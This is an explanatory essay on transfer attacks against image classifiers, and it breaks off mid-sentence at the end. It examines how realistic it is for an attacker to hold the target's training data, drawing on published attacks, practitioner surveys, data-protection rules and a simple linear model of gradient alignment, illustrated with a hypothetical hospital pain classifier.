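# Transfer attacks that rely on the target's training data, and how realistic that access is

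## What a transfer attack is and what it asks the attacker to know

A transfer attack is a way to fool a machine-learning model that the attacker cannot inspect. The attacker trains their own model, called the surrogate, and finds inputs that the surrogate gets wrong. They then send those inputs to the model they want to fool, called the target. The target often gets them wrong too, though researchers still disagree about why. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which introduced the term "adversarial example", already reported that inputs made to fool one network also fooled networks trained on different data.

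In most published tests, the surrogate is trained on the same training set as the target. This shared-data assumption makes the attack much easier. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found it odd in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, because an attacker who knows nothing about a company's model would be unlikely to have its whole training set, including the list of labels.

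Take their own example. A hospital uses an image classifier that grades pain from a patient's face, to help decide who needs care first. Outsiders have no query access, meaning that they cannot send the classifier pictures and see its answers. People who want prescription drugs, for themselves or to resell, have a reason to fool it anyway. They could photograph faces and grade the pain themselves, but medicine has many competing definitions of pain, so they probably would not know the hospital's exact grades. Suppose also that patients upload the photograph from home and never see the score, so that the attacker controls every pixel but gets no feedback. (With a camera at the bedside the attacker would have less precise control, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, point out about physical attacks in general.)

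### Making an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual example, in which two pictures look identical to a person but the network labels one "Panda" and the other something else.

The perturbation budget ε sets how much "slightly" allows. It is the largest change the attacker may make, by some stated measure of distance. For images the common choice is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which caps the change to each pixel value separately. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred transfer attacks, follows common practice and sets ε to 16/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a pixel at 120 may end up anywhere between 104 and 136. Under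 the $\ell_1$ norm, the attacker instead changes a few pixels a lot, which looks like salt-and-pepper noise. Budgets vary between papers, and *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2023) uses 8/255 on one image benchmark and 2/255 on another, so a success figure is hard to interpret without its ε.

To find the change, the attacker borrows the machinery of training. Training adjusts a model's parameters θ to make a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ small, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's output for input $x$ moves away from the correct label $y$. An attack holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the input instead, to make the loss large. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step, which moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.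 Projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard tool, takes many small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction and rate at which the loss rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, and α is the step size. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes, and the projection Π moves any pixel outside the budget back to the nearest permitted value. Wang and colleagues use ten steps of 1.6/255, so a pixel that moves in the same direction at every step uses up the budget exactly.

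Mądry and colleagues start from a random point inside the budget rather than the clean image. The pixel at 120 might start at 130, reach 136.4 after four upward steps, and be brought back to the limit of 136. The name is a little awkward because the loss goes up, and Kurakin and colleagues complain that an older method does the same thing from a different starting point. Mądry and colleagues restarted the method from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjecture from this that no attack using only gradients will do much better. Their conjecture applies to the model whose gradients the attacker has, and the hospital's attacker does not have the gradients of the hospital's model.

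### From the surrogate to the target

The update rule contains θ, the parameters of the model under attack. Without them, the attacker has to go the long way round:

1. Get data. The attacker collects photographs of faces and attaches a pain grade to each.
2. Train a surrogate on them. Richards and colleagues let the attacker use the same architecture as the target, on the grounds that so many developers build on the same few public networks.
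3. Attack the surrogate. This is projected gradient descent as above, with the surrogate's parameters in place of the target's.
4. Send the result to the target. The attacker uploads the altered photograph and hopes. Richards and colleagues allow only one such campaign, because a failed attempt could alert the defender.

Success at step 3 is a poor predictor of success at step 4. Wang and colleagues ran a ten-step attack (the update rule above, started from the clean image) on 1,000 images, with the network ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The altered images fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time, VGG-16, another network of the same broad family, 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, 7.5% of the time. A small refinement, which carries momentum from one step to the next, raised the last two figures to 57.9% and 14.5%. Kurakin and colleagues put the general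 range of transfer rates at a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the dataset.

An attacker who plans to transfer an adversarial image changes it more than is needed to fool the surrogate, because an image that only just crosses the surrogate's decision boundary may still be on the correct side of the target's. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, therefore use the allowed perturbation to make the surrogate as confidently wrong as possible.

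### Four things an attacker may know

Demontis and colleagues describe what an attacker knows as a list of four items, $\kappa = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, \mathbf{w})$:

- $\mathcal{D}$, the training data
- $\mathcal{X}$, the features, i.e. the form in which inputs reach the model
- $f$, the learning algorithm, together with the objective it minimises
- $\mathbf{w}$, the parameters that come out of training (θ in the update rule)

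A white-box attacker knows all four. Hardly any outsider knows this much, but the case is useful because it puts an upper bound on the damage. The transfer attacker in Demontis and colleagues' scheme has $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, \hat{f}, \hat{\mathbf{w}})$, where a hat marks a substitute for the target's own component. This attacker collects their own data, picks their own algorithm and learns their own parameters. Only the features are the same as the target's, which is a very small assumption for images because the features are known to be pixels.

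The shared-data assumption gives the attacker the target's actual training set $\mathcal{D}$ instead of an estimate $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$. Mądry and colleagues make this assumption in passing when they describe a transfer attacker as having less specific information, such as the rough architecture and the training set. Researchers use "black-box" both for attackers with the exact data and for those with only an estimate, because neither has the target's parameters. But an attacker who has the exact data and the exact training algorithm can rerun the training, and lacks only the random choices made during the original run.

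Query access is better treated as a way to make up for not knowing the four items than as a fifth item. How much it helps depends on what the target returns. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, distinguishes targets that return only a label, scores for the top few labels, or a score for every label. An attacker with query access can search directly for a change that flips the answer, without a surrogate, or can submit chosen images and train a surrogate on the answers. Richards and colleagues note that the second approach implicitly gives the attacker information about the entire training set, so queries partly replace the data. None of this helps against the hospital, where the attacker works entirely from a local surrogate. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) calls this setting "no-box".

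### A scale of data access

The attacker's dataset, $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$, can resemble the target's training data closely or only loosely. Demontis and colleagues say it would "ideally" come from the same distribution as the target's, but many attackers will have a worse match than that, and a few will have a closer one.

| Data access | What the attacker holds | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Exact training set | Every example the target learned from | A leaked copy of the full set of graded photographs |
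| Part of the training set | Some of those examples | The photographs from one ward |
| Same-distribution data | Fresh examples from the same source | New photographs of the hospital's patients, with the same cameras and the same graders |
| Same task, another source | Examples that someone else collected for the same purpose | Pain photographs from a clinic abroad |
| Unrelated data | Examples for some other task | Pictures of animals and furniture |
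| None | No examples at all | Nothing to train on |

Data overlap is the share of training examples that the surrogate and the target have in common. It is 100% when the attacker has the exact training set, between zero and 100% when the attacker has part of it, and zero for every other row of this table. The phrase "zero overlap" can therefore mislead, because it covers very different levels of access. When Richards and colleagues test zero overlap with a shared list of labels, they divide one public benchmark into two halves and give one to each model. Their attacker still has data from the same distribution as the target's, which is far more than the hospital's attacker could count on.

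Suya and colleagues use a coarser scale of complete, partial and no overlap. They define overlap on distributions because they consider these more fundamental than the particular samples, so "complete overlap" covers both the exact training set and fresh data from the same source. That is sensible for many purposes, but it can't show whether an attacker needs the hospital's actual records, because it puts an attacker who stole the records in the same category as one who never saw any of them.

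They also record the quantity of data separately from its quality. The table above doesn't account for quantity, so it is not a strict ranking. Ten photographs stolen from the training set are probably less useful than fifty thousand fresh ones. The "none" category is also imprecise, since an attacker with no data can download a model that someone else has trained. If that model was trained on a public collection that the hospital also used, the attacker benefits from the overlap without holding any pictures. Suya and colleagues therefore classify such attacks by the data used to train the downloaded model.

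The attacker's level of access in the table affects how well the attack works. In tests on eye, radiology and pathology images, *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) reported that attacks were considerably weaker when the surrogate and target models were developed on different data.

Knowing the label set, the list of classes a classifier can output, is separate from knowing the training data. Demontis and colleagues' scheme, which they write for two classes, does not cover it. Richards and colleagues vary it independently of the data, since an attacker can have either without the other. In the hospital example, an attacker might have half the photographs without knowing whether the hospital grades pain in three steps or eleven, or might find the grading scale in a leaflet but have no photographs. Uncertainty about the label set is worse in malware detection,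 because antivirus products recognise very different lists of malware families and keep changing them.

### When many parties hold the data

In federated learning, many parties, called clients, train one model together, and each legitimately holds part of the training set. Clients keep their own data and send only model updates. In the procedure that McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) describe in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, a server sends the current model to a random selection of clients, each client trains it further on its own examples and sends back the result, and the server averages the results, giving more weight to clients with more examples. The process then repeats. The clients may be phones, of which there can be billions, or organisations such as hospitals, for which Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) put the typical number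 at 2 to 100 in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*. If the hospital trains its pain classifier together with twenty others, a dishonest client among them already has part of the training set and doesn't need to steal any data. Li and colleagues study clients who behave well during training and afterwards build a surrogate from their own share. The attacker in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) is a present or former client who knows only the task, their own data and their own local model.

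### Two ways to count success

Transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples that fool the target, counting only those that fooled the surrogate and were made from inputs both models originally got right. Accuracy drop is the target's accuracy on clean inputs minus its accuracy on attacked inputs, whether or not the attack fooled the surrogate. The two measures can differ widely for the same attack.

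In an invented example, the hospital's classifier grades 90 of 100 clean photographs correctly. The surrogate grades 80 of those 90 correctly and gets the other 20 photographs wrong. Attack A fools the surrogate on 40 of the 80. Of these 40 altered photographs, 30 also fool the hospital's classifier, and its other answers do not change. The transfer rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%, while the classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, a drop of 30 points. The two figures differ mostly because the accuracy drop counts the other 40 of the 80, on which the attack failed to fool the surrogate, and the transfer rate leaves them out.

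Suppose attack B fools the surrogate on all 80 and the hospital's classifier on 40 of them. Its transfer rate is only 50%, but its accuracy drop is 40 points, so attack A is better on transfer rate and attack B on accuracy drop. A patient with a single photograph to upload can test it on the surrogate first and discard it if it fails there, so transfer rate is closer to that patient's odds. Accuracy drop is more useful to a hospital that wants to know how far its classifier degrades when every picture has been attacked.

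Papers also use other denominators. Wang and colleagues count every altered image that the target gets wrong, whether or not it fooled the surrogate. Attack A scores 40% by that count, which includes the ten photographs that the classifier misgraded from the start. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) uses a fooling rate that, like transfer rate, includes only images that fool the surrogate, but it does not require the target to have been right beforehand. Richards and colleagues report accuracy drop, which according to Xiong and colleagues is also the usual measure in federated learning. Li and colleagues report transfer rate and the target's remaining accuracy, which would be 60% for attack A.

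## Who could obtain the training data: audits, surveys and records

### What published tests assume

Researchers rarely give the attacker the target's training data on purpose. They download several well-known image classifiers, attack one, and see whether the others also misclassify the altered pictures. Most of these classifiers were trained on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, and sort pictures into the same 1,000 categories. The surrogate and the target therefore share a training set and a label set, even if no one has considered whether a real attacker would have either.

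*On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) checked 18 published attacks for overlap between the surrogate's training data and the target's. The data overlapped in at least 15 of them, and the labels in at least 17. Sixteen used ImageNet, alone or with other datasets. The two clear exceptions on data are both early, the attack in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and the "practical black-box" attack by Papernot and colleagues, which relies on query access instead.

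Jalwana and colleagues want a "pure" black-box test, in which the attacker may assume only that the target has a correct label available for the picture under attack. Without such a label, nobody could say whether the attack had worked.

Eighteen attacks is a small selection, but Suya and colleagues found much the same pattern in 164 attacks dating from 2014 to 2023. The largest category had no queries and complete overlap between the attacker's data and the target's, though in their scheme complete overlap need not mean the exact training set. Several categories were empty. Nobody had studied an attacker, with or without queries, who had plenty of data that matched the target's only partly or not at all. Yet they call this "perhaps the most relevant practical scenario", because anyone can collect roughly similar pictures from the internet, while very few people can sample from a company's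 private source. Their example is someone who attacks a medical image classifier using only ImageNet.

Some of the gaps come from how Suya and colleagues classify attacks. They record the amount of data as zero if an attacker downloads a pretrained network and collects no images, even if the network's developers trained it on a million unrelated photographs. Quite a few attacks work this way, and they would fill some of the gaps under a different scheme.

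Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, explicitly assume that the attacker knows nothing about the target except its training data. Their benchmark, TA-Bench, runs more than 30 attack methods on ImageNet classifiers. They say that, with few exceptions, recent work also assumes that the attacker either can train on the target's data or has at least one model that someone else trained on it. They cite 30 works that make one of these assumptions and two that do not.

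In other respects, Li and colleagues are careful about what TA-Bench assumes an attacker could know. Deployed classifiers usually resize and crop a picture before classifying it, but many earlier tests left this step out. When Li and colleagues included it, the targets' average accuracy under a basic attack rose from 86.16% to 87.79%, and they conclude that tests without it overestimate how vulnerable the targets are. They removed this unrealistic advantage, worth about 1.6 points, but still assume that the attacker has the training data, which is much more for an attacker to know.

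The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues defines the attacker's position by access to the model's architecture, parameters, loss function, gradients and output, and doesn't list training data. Their tests use standard public networks and ImageNet-style pictures, so in practice the models share a training set. They give one short paragraph to transfer between models with different training data. Their list of neglected problems includes outdated network weights, unreported computing costs, and attackers who never save their altered pictures as ordinary image files. They also call for "more complex and realistic scenarios", but don't mention who has the data.

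### What practitioners report

People who build these systems are better placed to say who can access the data. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 of them between April and July 2023. They recruited unpaid participants through social media, LinkedIn and online communities. About half had models in production, 15.5% worked in healthcare and 13.7% in cybersecurity. Each participant answered for a single project, and those with several could choose their favourite.

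Grosse and colleagues asked respondents whether their training data was accessible to third parties, under access control, or not accessible at all. The data was not accessible for 71.6% of the sample and accessible for 6.6% (18 people). Most of the remaining 21.8% probably skipped the question, since 20.7% left the one about public data sources blank. If so, Grosse and colleagues seem to have counted data under access control as not accessible, and about 8% of the people who answered had openly accessible data.

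They asked similar questions about the model's inputs, outputs and parameters. For a transfer attack, the combined answers are more informative than any single one.

| What outsiders can reach | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| They can submit inputs and see the outputs | 32.8% |
| Nothing | 25.1% |
| They can submit inputs but see no outputs | 7.4% |
| Training data, inputs and outputs, but not the parameters | 2.6% |
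| Inputs, outputs and parameters, but not the training data | 1.8% |
| Everything | 1.8% |

Another 25.1% did not answer all four questions, and the table omits any combination reported by fewer than 1.5%. The omitted combinations include the one most published tests use, in which the attacker has the training data and can submit an input but has nothing else.

Outsiders can sometimes access the training data, but rarely without other access to the system. In 4.7% of cases they could access the training data and submit inputs, and in nearly all of these they could also see the outputs. An attacker with this access has little reason to rely on transfer alone, because they can query the target directly.

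The pain classifier from the previous section belongs in the third row, since patients upload a photograph and never see the score. About 20 participants described such a system, with closed training data. An attacker against such a system depends on transfer, so Grosse and colleagues ask for more studies of transfer when the attacker knows neither the model nor the data.

Some of the training data described as "not accessible" came from public sources. Among participants whose data was closed to outsiders, 47.1% used no public data by their own estimates, but 17.4% took more than half of their data from public sources. Counting this second group and the participants with open data, an outsider might be able to assemble most of the training set for about 19% of the sample. This count is generous because it assumes that the outsider knows which public sources to use. Companies with more mature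 AI projects and participants with more AI experience tended to use less public data, though both correlations were weak (around −0.24).

Grosse and colleagues warn that the survey covers only the channels practitioners are aware of, so real exposure may be higher. The access question is limited to third parties, so the 6.6% excludes employees and clients, such as a nurse who could copy the hospital's photographs onto a memory stick. The questionnaire allowed educated guesses for the figures on public sources.

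The sample leans towards Europe and North America, where 77.1% of the companies had their headquarters. Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at about 6 percentage points. In a random sample, it would be nearer 3 points for a share as small as 6.6%, but this sample was not random because respondents chose to answer an unpaid survey they saw on LinkedIn.

Two other surveys add little on this point, because they cover practitioners' experience of attacks and concern about them and give no newer figure to compare with the 6.6%. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, had earlier asked 139 practitioners which attacks they had seen and which worried them. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference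 in 2023. Participants with a background in security tended to be more concerned about attacks, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference.

The best available figures are from 2023 and cover people who build or train models themselves. Grosse and colleagues did not send the questionnaire to anyone who said they worked only with a service such as ChatGPT. The figures may not represent companies that have since moved from training their own classifiers to renting a general-purpose model.

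### What stands in the way

The most common obstacle is that companies keep their data private. Richards and colleagues observe that many companies are willing to publish the type of model they use but rarely share their labelled data, whether for privacy or to stay ahead of competitors. In malware detection, according to Grosse and colleagues, even the way a program is turned into numbers for the model can be secret. In that case, an attacker with a large collection of malware would still not know what the target's training examples looked like.

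The hospital also has a legal duty to keep its training data secret. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats health data as a special category that organisations may process only under listed exceptions. In the United States, the privacy rules under HIPAA, a health-insurance law, limit what a hospital may disclose about identifiable patients. Those rules count a full-face photograph as an identifier, so the hospital could not publish the data just by removing names. Because a pain classifier needs faces, its training set is among the hardest medical data to release.

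These laws mainly constrain the holder of the data. They give the hospital strong reasons not to publish, but they are unlikely to deter someone who already plans to obtain drugs with a doctored photograph. Licences and access agreements have the same weakness. ImageNet's terms allow only non-commercial research and education, and some clinical collections require users to take a course and sign an agreement before downloading. An attacker can lie on the form or get a copy from someone who was granted access. The agreement does leave a name on record, which might deter a cautious attacker.

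The lawful alternative is to build a dataset from scratch, and Jalwana and colleagues give some idea of the work involved. They wrote a program that downloaded about 2 million images for the 1,000 ImageNet categories from services such as Flickr and Google's image search. They then checked the pictures in 25 of the categories by eye and removed about a quarter of them because they didn't match their labels.

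Jalwana and colleagues do not say how long the checking took. At one second per picture, checking 2 million pictures would take one person about 556 hours, or fourteen working weeks. If the pictures were spread evenly across categories, the 25 categories held about 50,000, which would take 14 hours. One determined person could therefore check the pictures for a narrow task, at least where anyone can judge the labels. The cleaned pictures were also good enough to train surrogates. Those with 25 categories correctly classified between 78.5% and 83.9% of the crawled pictures set aside for checking the surrogates.

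This crawl was easier than the hospital attacker's job would be. Jalwana and colleagues searched for ImageNet's category names, so they started with the target's label list. Almost anyone can also recognize a koala in a photograph, whereas grading pain from a face takes training. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 37.8% of participants relied on a domain expert for their project, and another 4% wanted one but had none available. An attacker would also have to find experts and explain what the pictures were for.

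Grosse and colleagues assume that attackers weigh the effort and expense of an attack against its benefits. A gang that resells prescription drugs might accept a few months of work, especially if one surrogate could serve many patients, but a single patient probably would not.

Label sets can be harder to get than images. In 2021, Richards and colleagues found that the image-recognition company Clarifai gave only a minimum number of classes for many of its models, with no full list, and that this was fairly common among commercial services. Google's Cloud Vision service used tens of thousands of labels, according to Suya and colleagues. Richards and colleagues also cite production models with up to 100 million classes, far more than an outsider could realistically reproduce. Companies also test unreleased features on live systems, so a model may recognise classes that its maker has never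 announced.

Even a perfect copy of the data goes out of date. Suppose someone steals all 40,000 of the hospital's photographs, and over the next year the hospital adds 10,000 more and retrains. The thief now holds 80% of the new training set. If the hospital also changes its pain scale, the photographs are still useful but their grades may not be.

### How an attacker might get it anyway

Many companies use data that anyone can download. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that this is still common, so they include partially overlapping training data in their experiments. Suya and colleagues describe a case where the shared-data assumption holds. A company trains on a public dataset and says so, perhaps in a research paper or on its website, and the attacker downloads the same files.

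The overlap probably comes more often from a ready-made model. In the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of participants fine-tuned a third-party model, meaning that they trained it further on their own data, and only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. If the hospital's developer started from a public ImageNet network, the attacker can start from the same one, and the two models will share most of their training before either is trained on patient data. The attacker would still lack the fine-tuning photographs, from which the model learned about pain.

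The 71.6% figure is hard to interpret because a participant could truthfully answer that outsiders had no access to the training data while running a model whose original training set was public. The questionnaire covered ready-made models in a separate question, and Grosse and colleagues did not combine the two answers.

Pictures an attacker collects from the open web can also overlap with the target's training data by accident. ImageNet's photographs came from web searches, and a new crawl of similar sites for the same category names may well return some of them. Some of the largest public image collections are lists of links with captions, which anyone with enough storage can use to rebuild the collection, except for pictures that have since disappeared. But the attacker still doesn't know which pictures the target's developer kept after filtering.

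Theft of training data is harder to count, though security researchers take it seriously. A classification of attacks by Tabassi and colleagues lists it separately as the "data access attack", which Kakkad and colleagues summarise as an attempt to get at a confidential training set in order to build a substitute model. The standard transfer attack also starts with building a substitute model, but it doesn't involve breaking in to get the data. The survey answers don't show how often such theft happens, since victims may not notice it and have little reason to disclose it if they do.

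An attacker can also try to get the data out of the model. Language models and image generators sometimes reproduce training examples word for word or nearly pixel for pixel. Classifiers give away much less, because a typical answer is one label or a handful of scores. Two methods that Grosse and colleagues describe still apply to them:

- Membership inference tests whether a particular example was in the training set, usually from the way the model responds to it. The attacker has to have the example already, so the method can't produce a stolen dataset. It could confirm a guess, for instance that the target's developer used a certain public collection.
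- Model inversion tries to regenerate training examples. The attacker trains a generator of images on the target's answers, and needs a lot of labelled data to do it. That data may differ from what the target learned from.

Both methods need queries. In the 2023 survey, 37.3% of participants ran a system that let outsiders submit inputs and see outputs, as membership inference requires. Neither method would work against the hospital, and where queries are possible, an attacker could use them to attack the system directly. Suya and colleagues think inversion could still strengthen black-box attacks for an attacker who starts with some data and a ready-made model, but they present this as a research direction rather than a demonstrated result.

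The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, but not the content itself. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, companies name large public datasets, describe other sources in general terms, and list the web domains that supplied the most scraped content. Large companies have to list the top 10% of domains, while smaller ones may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains.

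Such a summary could show that a model was trained on a particular public image collection, which might save an attacker some guesswork. But it does not have to list individual files, and companies can describe private datasets in broad terms to protect trade secrets, so nobody could rebuild the exact training set from it. The requirement also applies only to general-purpose models, so the developer of a classifier that only grades pain does not have to publish a summary.

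### The case for granting the data anyway

Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography holds that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Likewise, a classifier's defence shouldn't depend on the attacker's ignorance. Training data is a particularly bad secret to rely on, because a hospital can't replace its patients' faces as it would a leaked password, and it may never find out that somebody copied the photographs. On this view, a hospital that wants to know how badly its classifier could fail should assume that the attacker has every photograph.

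Grosse and colleagues partly agree, although their main complaint is that researchers are too generous to the attacker. They write that even if only a few companies match the assumptions in academic papers, "these systems have to be defended". In their sample, 18 of 271 people said that third parties could reach the training data. That small share would still amount to many systems if it held across the industry.

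Researchers also need to compare their methods, which is the purpose of TA-Bench. Earlier papers tested new attacks on different targets and with different basic settings, so it was hard to tell whether a new attack was better or its targets were easier to fool. Li and colleagues run every method against the same ten targets, on the same 5,000 pictures, all of which the targets classify correctly before the attack. If each team collected its own training data, a good result might come from better pictures rather than a better attack.

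Richards and colleagues reply that an attacker is likely to know less about the data than about the type of model, which is the reverse of what the usual test assumes. Their own attacker therefore knows the architecture and has to guess at the data, whereas TA-Bench gives the attacker all of the data but not the architecture.

This is a good reply to the worst-case argument. A worst-case evaluation should also give the attacker the model's parameters, which makes it a white-box attack rather than a transfer attack, and a realistic evaluation should follow Richards and colleagues. An attacker who has the hospital's complete records but doesn't know which of a few popular networks it uses seems to fit neither purpose. That combination does make sense when a company trains on a public dataset and discloses nothing else about its system, though the survey suggests that only a minority of systems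 are like this.

The argument from comparability is stronger, but it doesn't show that surrogates and targets must share a training set. A fair comparison only requires that every method face the same conditions. The designers of a benchmark could split ImageNet in two, train all the surrogates on one half and all the targets on the other, and publish both sets of models. Methods would be just as easy to compare, although the attacker would still have data from the same source as the target's. The drawback is that somebody would have to retrain dozens of networks that researchers can currently download for free.

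## Theory: why sharing training data should help an attack transfer

A transfer attack works better the more similarly the surrogate and the target respond to small changes in the input. Models trained on the same examples should respond more similarly. For small changes, a formula gives how much of the attack's effect carries over to another model, and a simple example shows how the training data affects that amount.

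### How much of the attack survives

Write $g$ for the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, and $\hat{g}$ for the surrogate's. If the attacker changes the input by a small amount δ, the target's loss rises by about $\delta^{\top} g$, the inner product of the change and the target's gradient. The attacker can't see $g$, so they pick the δ that raises the surrogate's loss the most. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, which caps the straight-line length of the change, the best choice is a step of length ε along the surrogate's own gradient. Demontis and colleagues substitute this step into the target's loss:

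$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat{g}^{\top} g}{\|\hat{g}\|_2} \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\|g\|_2$$

The right-hand side is the rise that a white-box attacker would get by stepping along $g$ itself. Dividing the transfer attacker's rise by the white-box rise gives

$$R = \frac{\hat{g}^{\top} g}{\|\hat{g}\|_2\,\|g\|_2}$$

which is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Demontis and colleagues call it gradient alignment. If the gradients point the same way, the attacker loses nothing by using a surrogate. At 60 degrees half the effect survives, at 90 degrees none does, and beyond 90 degrees the attack lowers the target's loss. An attacker can make up for poor alignment with a larger change, because a cosine of $R$ calls for $1/R$ times the budget. At 0.67 that is half as much again, which a person might notice.

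Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the surviving share is instead $(S - D)/(S + D)$, where $S$ is the sum of the absolute values of the target's gradient over the pixels where the two gradients have the same sign, and $D$ is the same sum over the pixels where the signs differ.

Whether an attack succeeds depends on the size of the target's gradient, $S = \|g\|$, as well as on alignment. A badly aligned attack can still succeed if the target's gradient is large. The attacker's data does not affect $S$.

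Demontis and colleagues add a third quantity, $V$, which does depend on the attacker's side. It is the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given input when the attacker retrains on new training sets drawn from the same source. A surrogate with a high $V$ has bumps in its loss that come from its particular training sample. An attack can climb one of these bumps and get stuck, and a target trained on a different sample may not have a bump there. Demontis and colleagues therefore recommend simple surrogates, trained with a penalty on large weights.

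They tested the theory on handwritten 8s and 9s, training the target on 5,900 images and the surrogate on 5,900 others. Pairs of models with better alignment tended to have a higher ratio of transfer error to white-box error. Gu and colleagues describe a related measure that doesn't use the small-change approximation. It compares how far the target's output moves under the transferred attack with how far it moves under a white-box attack. A real attacker can't use either measure, because computing it requires the target's gradients.

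### A linear example

The formula for $R$ doesn't mention training data. To see how the data gets in, it helps to take the simplest possible models. (The example and its numbers are an illustration and come from none of the papers.)

Suppose the labels follow a linear rule plus noise with variance σ². The rule is a true weight vector $w^*$ of length 1 over $d$ independent features, each with variance 1. The attacker and the target each estimate the weights by least squares, which minimizes the total squared error on their own training examples. The attack uses the same loss as Demontis and colleagues, $-y f(x)$. For a linear model, the gradient of this loss with respect to the input is $-y$ times the model's weights at every input, so the cosine between the two gradients equals the cosine between the two estimated weight vectors.

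Each estimate equals $w^*$ plus an error. With $n$ examples, and $n$ well above $d$, the squared length of the error is about $v = \sigma^2 d/n$. Errors from separate samples are at right angles on average. But if the two sides share a fraction ρ of their examples, the same noise enters both estimates, and the inner product of the errors is about $\rho v$. The two estimates therefore have an inner product of about $1 + \rho v$ and a squared length of about $1 + v$ each, which gives

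$$\cos \approx \frac{1+\rho v}{1+v}$$

With 100 features and a noise variance of 10, the cosines are as follows.

| Examples on each side | $v$ | No overlap | 50% overlap | 100% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

In the numerator, the 1 comes from the rule that both models are trained to learn, and $\rho v$ comes from chance patterns in the examples they share. With 1,000 examples, chance patterns make up half of each estimate's squared length, so sharing the data doubles the cosine. With 10,000, they make up much less, so sharing the data raises the cosine only slightly. Averaged over inputs, $V$ is also about $v$ here, so a surrogate that changes a lot from one training sample to another has learned a lot from chance patterns.

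The attacker will often have less data than the target. If the attacker has 1,000 examples and the target has 10,000, their errors are 1 and 0.1. The cosine is then $1.1/\sqrt{2 \times 1.1}$, or about 0.74, if the attacker's examples all come from the target's training set, and $1/\sqrt{2 \times 1.1}$, or about 0.67, if they are fresh examples from the same source.

The ratio between those two figures is 1.1, which is one plus the target's $v$. It stays at 1.1 however many examples the attacker has, up to 10,000. Stealing records rather than collecting new ones therefore helps only to the extent that the target has learned chance features of its training set. In the hospital's case, about 1,530 new photographs would be as good as 1,000 stolen ones, and 10,000 new ones would be much better, at 0.91.

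Suppose the attacker instead collects data from a different source, such as the clinic abroad, whose true weight vector has a cosine of 0.6 with the hospital's. Every cosine for fresh data is then multiplied by 0.6. The attacker reaches 0.40 with 1,000 examples and 0.55 with 10,000, but can't exceed 0.6 with any amount of data, so 1,000 new photographs of the hospital's own patients would be more useful than a million from the clinic.

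The amount of data, its source and whether it includes the target's own examples each have a separate effect. A result reported for "zero overlap" could therefore correspond to 0.40, 0.67 or 0.91.

### Where deep networks break the example

Least squares has one solution for a given training set, but a deep network can learn different weights each time it is trained on the same data, because training starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order.

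A crude way to allow for this is to give each model a second error, of squared length $u$, that comes from its own training run and that no data can remove. If $u$ is 0.25 and both sides have 10,000 examples, the cosine is 0.81 with the exact training set and 0.74 with fresh data. The thief still has the 10% advantage, but having the exact data is no longer equivalent to white-box access.

The size of $u$ for real networks has to be measured, and it may be fairly small. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, trained ten copies of the ResNet-18 network on the CIFAR-10 image collection, changing only the random seed. They looked for a single change that would make a network classify 20 pictures of one class as another chosen class. Changes to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the copies they had not attacked. Changes to a network's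 internal layers mostly failed on the other copies.

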